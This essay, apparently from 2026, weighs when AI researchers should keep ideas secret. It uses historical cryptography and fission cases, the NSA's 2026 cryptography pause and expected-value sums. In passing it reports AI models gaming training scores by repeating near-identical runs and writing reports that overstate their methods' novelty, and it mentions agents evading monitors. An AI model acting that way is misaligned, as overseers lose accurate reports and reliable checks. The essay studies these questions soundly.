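The NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Faisal (2026) summarised the *New York Times* report of this request in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Reuters' sources said that Google had paused too, and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei thought it was unclear whether every company had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their statement.

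The same Reuters sources said the NSA was also considering measures that would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, let the NSA see any significant code-breaking result first, and have companies limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide "who sees what when." Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, said that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math" and predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies would carry on.

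Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, treated how to disclose discoveries and whether to slow them as separate questions, which a pause combines. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, because defenders need time to assess them and respond, but she opposed slowing the discoveries themselves. People trust modern cryptography because experts have spent decades publicly trying to break it, and she saw no way to confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument does not depend on it.

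Her distinction between research and disclosure is sound, but the two are harder to separate when somebody may steal the results. American intelligence officials feared that China might steal them, according to VandeHei. A company that stops looking for weaknesses has fewer findings to steal. The value of a pause therefore depends partly on whether a rival is more likely to steal a finding or to make it independently. If theft is the main danger, better security would address it with less disruption than a long pause.

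A long pause would also leave defenders without information they need. Everyone is being told to move to the post-quantum standards, and the best evidence that those standards are safe would be failed attempts to break them with the strongest AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI made this case for testing and cited Goldwasser. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months. The NSA's small team could do some of the testing, but other countries and private companies would then have to trust results they could not see. Letting vetted outside cryptographers study the findings, as IBBIS does with protein data, would reduce that problem. However, a clearance requirement might exclude many of the best candidates, and some foreign cryptographers already fear losing access to their own work.

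### The voluntary review of 1981

The NSA had clashed with cryptographers before. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) begins in 1977, when an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society from his home address to warn that presenting cryptography papers at its symposium might break arms-export law. The symposium went ahead, and the NSA's director denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep his own encryption device secret or face a fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order within months, after protests.

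The American Council on Education formed a group of nine in 1980 to settle such disputes. It included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review but rejected it. None of the members had sought a security clearance for the task, and they felt they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

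Under the system they proposed, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would reply promptly with any cuts or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals would remain free to ignore the result. Davida, the only member to dissent, doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems, and feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

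By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It found security problems in two and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. As with Breit's wartime committee, reviewing papers one at a time let most research through. The figures do not show how many authors kept their papers from the NSA or avoided sensitive subjects. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through, especially as more researchers entered the field.

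The programme still existed in 1989, but it could not stop a determined individual. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* covers a paper that Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, had given to several colleagues to review. Xerox had also shown it to officials while applying to export a computer program. One reviewer worried that the NSA was restricting the paper and passed a copy to John Gilmore, who circulated it. Gilmore said he had heard that Xerox delayed publication to protect its business with intelligence agencies. Xerox denied that NSA pressure played any part in the delay. If Gilmore was right, companies with government contracts, possibly including AI companies, may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request.

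Other controls caused more conflict than the voluntary review. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how officials applied export rules to academic research even at open meetings in the United States, because foreigners might be listening. In the 1990s the government also tried to restrict the use and export of many advanced encryption programs, but eventually failed.

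Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the 1981 arrangement. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject and rarely found a problem. AI research lacks these advantages, except perhaps expert reviewers, and most of those work for the companies that would profit from the ideas. Even in cryptography, the breakthrough the NSA had feared eventually came from companies testing AI models, and those companies don't have to submit anything to a journal. The clearances and first look now under discussion would go much further than the system Davida opposed, although their immediate cause is AI, not the voluntary review.

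### Coordinated disclosure and its limits

Withholding details while defenders prepare is normal in software security, where the practice is called coordinated disclosure. Suppose a researcher discovers that a message can make an email program reveal its users' passwords. She reports this privately to the program's maker, which releases a patch, often within weeks. After an agreed period she publishes the flaw, so that users know why they must update and other programmers can avoid the same mistake. The deadline also pressures the company to fix a flaw it might otherwise ignore.

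Anthropic and OpenAI followed the first part of this procedure, but they announced no date for publishing the details. A short deadline would be hard to justify, because no single company can repair the affected algorithms and thousands of organisations must replace them. But without any deadline, outsiders can't tell when the details no longer need to be secret. The NSA was also an unusual recipient for the warning, because it might find an unrepaired weakness useful for spying, whereas a software company generally wants its product repaired. The NSA's public call for faster replacement suggests that it prioritised defence in this case, at least for American networks.

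Coordinated disclosure works when publication helps defenders more than attackers in the end. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) analysed when this is true in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Publishing gives attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to use it. It gives defenders a lot if it brings more people to work on a solution, a good solution is possible, and that solution can spread easily. Shevlane and Dafoe found that these conditions often favour publishing software flaws. They warned that AI researchers had borrowed this conclusion without checking that the conditions held in their own field.

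The main reason for doubt is that many harms from AI have no equivalent of a software patch. A company can't release an update that makes the public resistant to convincing fake articles, and OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's writing was far less accurate than it needed to be. Shevlane and Dafoe advised AI researchers to learn from a wider range of fields and then write rules suited to their own.

By their test, the December weaknesses are a much more favourable case than an idea for building AGI, because defenders already have a solution. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the study of how to break codes. The world was already replacing its older algorithms for fear of quantum computers, though this can't protect encrypted messages that somebody has already copied and stored.

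| Question | Ordinary software flaw | December 2026 weaknesses | Design idea for AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would others find it anyway? | Often | Probably, with similar AI models | Depends on its lead time |
| Who could misuse it? | Many criminals | Probably only governments, for now | Any developer with enough computing power |
| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch | Yes, the post-quantum standards | No reliable one |
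| How fast can the defence spread? | Often within weeks | Months to years | Nobody has one to spread |

Delay is useful in cryptography because engineers know what to do with the time and can measure how much of the work is finished. If a researcher delays publishing an AGI design for a year, she gains a year of alignment research, but nobody can say whether that will be enough or when publication will become safe. It is also unclear whom she should tell, because the companies best equipped to examine a more powerful AI design would have good reason to build it, whereas the makers of an email program have good reason to remove a flaw.

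The comparison with software is closer when the secret is a flaw in an existing AI system. Someone who discovers how an agent can evade its monitor can tell the developer, who can fix the monitor before the details become public. The researcher with the memory scheme could do the same if she found a flaw in an existing agent's memory, but she couldn't use this procedure to decide when to publish a new design that makes agents more capable.

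## What the cases share, where they differ, and the criteria that follow

The memory researcher can't use coordinated disclosure to decide about a new design, but she can look at when secrecy has worked and why. The table compares the nine cases. Anthropic withheld nothing about induction heads, so that row lists the drawbacks and benefits of publishing.

| Case | What was withheld | Who had to cooperate | How long it held | What broke it | What it cost | What it achieved |
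| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission, 1939–1940 | Neutron counts, then reactor and plutonium papers | Physicists in four countries in 1939; American editors and authors in 1940 | Weeks in 1939; up to six years from 1940 | Joliot's refusal; later, the end of the war | Allied physicists missed useful results, and authors waited for credit | Nothing clear in 1939; from 1940 it hid American progress |
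| Bird flu, 2011–2012 | Methods and mutations in two papers | The authors, two journals and someone to control access | About six months | Nobody could run the access system | Slower sharing with flu laboratories, distrust abroad | Time to review the risk |
| MIRI, from 2018 | Most new research | Its own staff | Eight years so far | Nothing yet | Outside criticism, recruits, informed donors | Unknown |
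| Conjecture, 2022–2026 | An unknown number of projects | Staff who knew each project | Unknown | Unknown | Probably slower work | Unknown |
| Induction heads, 2022 | Nothing | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable | Helped people design more efficient models | Drew researchers to interpretability |
| Independent researchers | Opinions and theories about AGI design | One person each | Often years | Others had the idea or took another route | Vaguer debate, missed criticism | Little that anyone can point to |
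| AI companies, from 2019 | GPT-2's weights; later, architectures and training methods | Company staff, and groups able to copy the work | Six months for GPT-2; over three years for GPT-4's design | Two students copied GPT-2 | Outsiders can't separate safety from commercial motives | Time for four studies of GPT-2 |
| METR and Anthropic, 2026 | Most of the strongest evidence on research speed | METR and Anthropic | One month so far | Nothing yet | Readers can't check the main finding | METR could publish its conclusions |
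| Cryptography, 2026 | Algorithms, methods and discovery dates | Two companies and the US government | Some months so far | Nothing yet | Rumours, and a pause in research | An early warning to defenders |

Chain-of-thought prompting is missing from the Conjecture row because nobody is known to have kept it secret.

### Why some secrets lasted and some delays helped

Secrets lasted weeks or months when they depended on rival laboratories or on people in several countries, and years when one person or organisation could keep them alone. Outsiders can't tell whether keeping the longer-lived ones did any good. Breit's wartime committee is an exception to this pattern, since it relied on editors and authors across the United States but was still nominally operating in June 1945, according to the Smyth Report. By then it had almost nothing to review, because most American physicists had gone into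 war work.

Delay helped most when somebody used the time. OpenAI's partners studied GPT-2, and network operators are now replacing their cryptography. The board that reviewed the bird flu papers also had a plan, but board member Ken Berns recalls in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on".

Secrecy usually gives only a short lead when many people could make the same discovery. According to Weart's list of steps towards the atomic bomb, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out between June 1939 and February 1940 that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable moderator. Withholding Szilard's reactor paper therefore kept some calculations from the other groups, but not the main idea. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that former Manhattan Project scientists argued after the war that there was "no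 secret to be kept". They thought secrecy could at best slightly impede a country whose scientists were equally capable, and that it had serious drawbacks. A slight delay can still be worthwhile, but only if someone will use the extra time.

Weart's list also illustrates how much the harm from publishing an idea depends on its completeness. No single discovery showed how to build a bomb. A partial idea does less harm on its own, but its discoverer may not see what it is part of, as when the Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium. An idea that a competent reader could use the same week needs more care, even if it is less important.

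The audience affects both the harm and the benefit of publishing an idea. Researchers ignored chain-of-thought prompting when gamers described it and adopted it after Google described it. The induction head paper reached a few people who needed no persuading because they were already looking for a substitute for attention.

A secret can slow rivals down and still leave the public worse off, so whether it hides a risk from overseers is a separate question. METR's redacted report raised this problem in the case of a company, and it can arise with governments too. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, reports that Axios likened the NSA's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". If one agency is the only outsider that knows about a danger, nobody can check how the agency handles it.

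### How quickly AI can rediscover an idea

Automated research may be shortening lead times. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested this by asking two models to match a recent human invention they had never seen: Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% without a correction for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

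Newer models still did not fully solve the task, even though they had probably seen the human paper in training. Owen and Bye concluded that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as having them. This suggests that a researcher who describes a training method but keeps her code private still slows others down, including those with AI. But Epoch tested one invention, and the models worked without human help. A leading company could combine experienced staff with far more attempts, so the delay might be much shorter.

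In mathematics, some lead times are already very short. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes two groups that submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography about three hours apart. Members of both groups had heard the open question in the same talk that month, and both groups had used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Seyoon Ragavan, who wrote one proof, had tried the problem without success a couple of years earlier. This time he went from idea to paper in about two weeks. Prabhanjan Ananth, who co-wrote the other proof, said that when someone mentions an open problem, people now first check whether GPT can solve it.

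AI probably shortens lead times first where answers are easy to check. A mathematician can verify a proof, but comparing two training methods takes expensive experiments, and luck can make a useless method look good. Both of Epoch's models exploited this by repeating nearly identical training runs until the scores rose. Public records of discoveries fit this pattern. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that reported vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, widely used encryption software, rose from six in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably accelerated too, but seven long-running series on the efficiency of algorithms, including a contest to train a small language model quickly, showed no clear change of pace. METR noted that AI companies may be making such discoveries and keeping them private.

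More controlled tests suggest the gap may close. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design experiments for a separate coding agent to run. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the compute. By that measure, leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores have kept improving at the earlier, slower pace. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 to speed up a training script needed about 4.4 hours of work to get as far as people using the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* still finds that agents lack enough creativity and judgement, and lists limited compute and the need for real-world data as further constraints.

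If automated research keeps getting faster, leads will get shorter and human review will use up more of them. A three-month review takes half of a six-month lead and all of a three-month one, so researchers will need to choose reviewers and settle confidentiality terms before they have an idea to keep private. A precise statement of an unsolved problem will reveal more, because readers can give it directly to a model. It will also be harder to tell who already has an idea. If one company has found it privately, publishing will mainly help that company's rivals catch up, which makes the race closer without advancing the frontier much.

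### Questions to ask, in order

The researcher can turn these variables into a series of questions. Oversight comes first because it can override a good reason for secrecy, and lead time comes next because, if it is very short, most of the later questions don't need to be answered.

| Question | Default | Exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Would silence hide a danger from people who oversee the system or could be hurt by it? | If so, tell them now | Leave out details that would help someone cause the harm |
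| 2. How many people could find the idea, and how soon? | If someone probably will within three months, treat it as public | A prominent researcher shouldn't promote a neglected technique |
| 3. Does a defence exist that needs time to spread? | If so, tell the defenders first and set a publication date | Publish early if attackers are already using the weakness |
| 4. How much work would a reader still have to do? | Share the findings and hold back code and settings | If a short summary is enough to rebuild the idea, protect the summary too |
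| 5. Who will read it, and will they believe it? | An unknown author can assume few readers | A working demonstration, or specialists already searching for the idea |
| 6. Is the safety gain clearly larger than the expected acceleration? | If so, publish | If success would change how leading developers build models, ask two outsiders first |
| 7. Who needs to know, and when will the author decide again? | The smallest group that can do the useful work and includes a critic; review after half the lead time, and within six months | Review at once if somebody publishes something close |

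The word "clearly" matters in the sixth question because of the unilateralist's curse. When the case for publishing is only slightly stronger than the case against, the curse is a reason to wait and consult.

The agent memory scheme has no hidden danger, and there is no patch that users need time to install. Many teams could invent it within about six months. A programmer could rebuild it from a one-paragraph description, so withholding the code would achieve little. But the author is unknown and has few readers. If the safety gain is large enough, she might show the scheme to two colleagues, set a review date two weeks away, and then publish unless they find a serious problem. She should describe the readable records and the performance gain together, so that anyone who wants the gain at least sees how to build the safer version.

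### Methods, insights, measurements and dangers

An alignment researcher has little reason to publish a capability method that has no safety use. She loses some credit by keeping it private, but this doesn't set back safety research. If the method also has a safety use, she has to estimate how much publishing it would advance both safety and capabilities. Publication is usually favoured if others would soon discover the method anyway. A longer expected delay favours sharing it only with the few people who would use it for safety.

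It is harder to share only part of a conceptual insight, because even a summary often gives away the whole idea. Conceptual insights also need criticism more than methods do, since no quick experiment will show that a theory is confused. A sensible default is to discuss the theory in a small group with at least one sceptic. The group should meet again every six months to consider whether the theory could be applied to real systems. If it couldn't, as with logical induction, the author can publish.

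Researchers should normally publish measurements of what AI can do, because overseers need them and developers already know much of what they contain. The test questions are a reasonable exception. Sherburn keeps TasteVal's tasks private so that future models can't learn them in training, which makes the published results more trustworthy. An evaluator may also have to leave out details of how a company divides its computing power, but should then tell readers that something is missing and whether the conclusion depends on it.

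Researchers who discover a danger should first tell the people who can fix it, and the first public statement needs as much care as keeping the secret. After the NSA's warning of 2 December, people confused the withheld weaknesses with Anthropic's published research on post-quantum algorithms. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) describes speculation that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Three days after the warning, OpenAI and Anthropic stated that there was no immediate threat and that their findings were unrelated to Anthropic's published research. Both statements could have come with the first warning, since neither would have helped an attacker much.

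### Two worked sums

The sixth question asks for a comparison, and a rough calculation can show what it depends on. If an idea would supply 2% of the field's progress over six months, having it at the start of those months saves about 2% of six months. Most ideas don't work, so the researcher multiplies by the chance that this one does:

expected acceleration = chance it works × lead time × share of overall progress

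To weigh this against the safety gain, she also needs to estimate how many months of alignment work the idea would save if it worked. The inputs below are illustrative.

| | Agent memory idea | Foundational insight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance it works | 10% | 10% |
| Lead time | 6 months | 60 months |
| Share of overall progress | 2% | 20% |
| **Expected acceleration** | **0.012 months** | **1.2 months** |
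| Alignment work saved if it works | 0.5 months | 6 months |
| **Expected safety gain** | **0.05 months** | **0.6 months** |

She should publish the memory idea, because it would bring AGI closer by about nine hours but save a day and a half of alignment work. She should keep the foundational insight private, since it would bring AGI about five weeks closer and save only half that much time on alignment.

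Researchers often argue about whether an idea would work, but its chance of success can't change either answer in this comparison. It multiplies both the harm and the benefit, so it affects only how much is at stake.

The input most likely to change the answer for the memory idea is its share of progress. Publishing becomes a mistake if that share exceeds about 8%. The contest to train a small language model quickly offers a comparison. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that a training method called Muon cut the time needed by 21%, and METR cites an estimate that all improvements since 2019 have cut it about 700-fold. On a logarithmic scale, Muon made up about 3.5% of seven years' progress, or half of an average six months' worth. If the memory idea mattered that much to AI as a whole, its share would be 50%, the expected acceleration would be 0.3 months, and she should keep it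 private. But few ideas are as good as Muon, and the contest covers only a small part of AI development.

Whether she should publish the foundational insight depends heavily on how soon others would find it. If they would take 30 months instead of 60, the harm of publishing would equal the benefit, and if they would take less than that, she should publish. A general speed-up in research might not change the decision, because it could also halve the calendar time that the insight saves alignment researchers. But she should publish if AI becomes better at rediscovering such ideas than at using them for alignment.

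Her third option is to share the foundational insight with ten alignment researchers. Suppose this would bring half the safety gain, 0.3 months, and no acceleration unless someone leaked it. A leak would have the same effect as publishing, a net loss of 0.6 months. If each of the ten has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10% and the expected net gain is 0.21 months, which is better than publishing or staying silent. If each has a 4% chance, the chance of a leak rises to 34% and the expected gain disappears, so her choice of recipients can matter as much as the idea.

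### Objections to a checklist

The inputs are guesses, and if three of them are each wrong by a factor of three, the product can be wrong by a factor of 27. The foundational insight's 1.2 months could then be anything from about a day to more than two and a half years. The calculation is still useful for finding out which guess the answer depends on. A researcher can change each input in turn by a factor of three and act on the result only if no change reverses the answer. The memory idea passes this test. The foundational insight fails because a lead time of 20 months would reverse the answer, so the researcher should treat her decision as unsettled and consult a small group.

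Another objection is that a researcher is a poor judge of her own ideas. She may exaggerate an idea's danger because having a dangerous secret is flattering, or understate it because she wants to publish. She can ask a colleague about general odds, such as how often an independent researcher's new memory design becomes widely used, without describing her idea. She can also write down her estimates and compare them on the review date with what has happened. After five ideas, she will know whether she tends to overestimate lead time.

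She shouldn't rely on the AI she worked with to correct her bias. Epoch's models wrote reports that exaggerated the novelty of their methods and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had used. One of the quantum cryptography papers nearly made a similar mistake. Just before posting it, Ananth remembered seeing the AI's construction somewhere, and found that other researchers had published essentially the same one earlier that year. The proof of its security was new. A thorough literature search takes relatively little effort and may show that the idea is already public.

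The hardest objection to answer is that rare ideas may cause most of the harm. In the worked sums, one foundational insight does as much damage as a hundred memory ideas. A checklist could be right about 99 ideas, miss the hundredth and still do more harm than good. As Hobbhahn and Chan warned, a good record with ordinary ideas is therefore weak evidence that the checklist works.

Early tests may not identify the exceptions either. Many training methods barely help small models, or even make them worse, but become more valuable as training compute grows. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses hypothetical figures for a method that is 1.1 times as efficient in a small training run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A researcher testing it at home would see only the small gain and think the method trivial.

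The best response is to review some ideas more closely than others. For most ideas, the author can work through the questions in an afternoon. But if an idea would, if it worked at full scale, change how leading developers build their models, the author should take it to two outsiders even when her own test is disappointing. This would catch some of the rare ideas. It would probably have missed the induction head paper, which proposed no new model, and no checklist is likely to catch a danger that nobody has thought of. The alternative is to withhold everything that might conceivably matter, but MIRI's experience suggests that this has serious drawbacks too.

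### The practical limits of privacy

People who leak an idea often mean well, like the reviewer who shared Merkle's cryptography paper. Confidentiality agreements make people more careful, but someone who believes that secrecy is wrong may break one. A researcher should therefore explain why she wants an idea kept private, and share it with people who agree with the reason. She should also decide in advance what she will say if part of it gets out, because a confused denial attracts attention.

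AI assistants pose a newer difficulty, because a researcher who develops an idea with a commercial assistant sends every draft to the company that runs it, which may be the company best placed to build a more powerful system. Whether the company stores the conversation, lets staff read it or trains on it depends on the product and her settings, so she should check both before she begins. An assistant that remembers earlier sessions could also carry the idea into a document she later shares. Running an open-weights model on her own computer avoids these problems, but models small enough to run there are usually less capable.

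The assistant's help is also evidence about how soon others might find the idea. If the assistant produced the central idea after a short prompt, anyone who asks a similar question may get the same answer. Ananth said he had been preparing himself for a rival paper because everybody has access to ChatGPT.

AI companies can lengthen lead times by limiting what their public models will help with. METR's note on discovery quotes Anthropic's statement that it had limited Fable 5's usefulness for building frontier language models. At first the model gave weaker help without telling the user, but the restriction later became explicit. Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening safeguards that keep their commercial and internal models from being used to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such limits slow outsiders more than they slow a company that can remove them for its own staff,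 and they may also hinder alignment researchers.

Keeping work private hurts researchers most when they have not yet made their names. Breit promised the physicists eventual credit, and they received it. According to APS News (2024), the editor of the *Physical Review* sent the withheld papers for publication in March 1946. But an author who had submitted one in mid-1940 had waited nearly six years, longer than many doctorates take. AI may increase the pressure on junior researchers. The cryptographer Anne Broadbent, whose earlier work was a basis for both quantum cryptography papers, worries that AI can now do the kind of work she would normally give to graduate students.

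A junior researcher can at least prove when she had an idea. A hash function turns a document into a short code from which nobody can practically reconstruct it. If she publishes the code now and the document later, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the document existed on the earlier date. She should post the code without comment, since a note announcing a dangerous secret would draw attention to the idea.

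However, a date doesn't give a researcher a salary or a job. Employers and funders who ask for secrecy should let a trusted senior researcher read the private work and write references based on it, and should pay for the time it takes, much as Szilard proposed in 1939. Supervisors should also give every student on a private project a second project that the student can publish.
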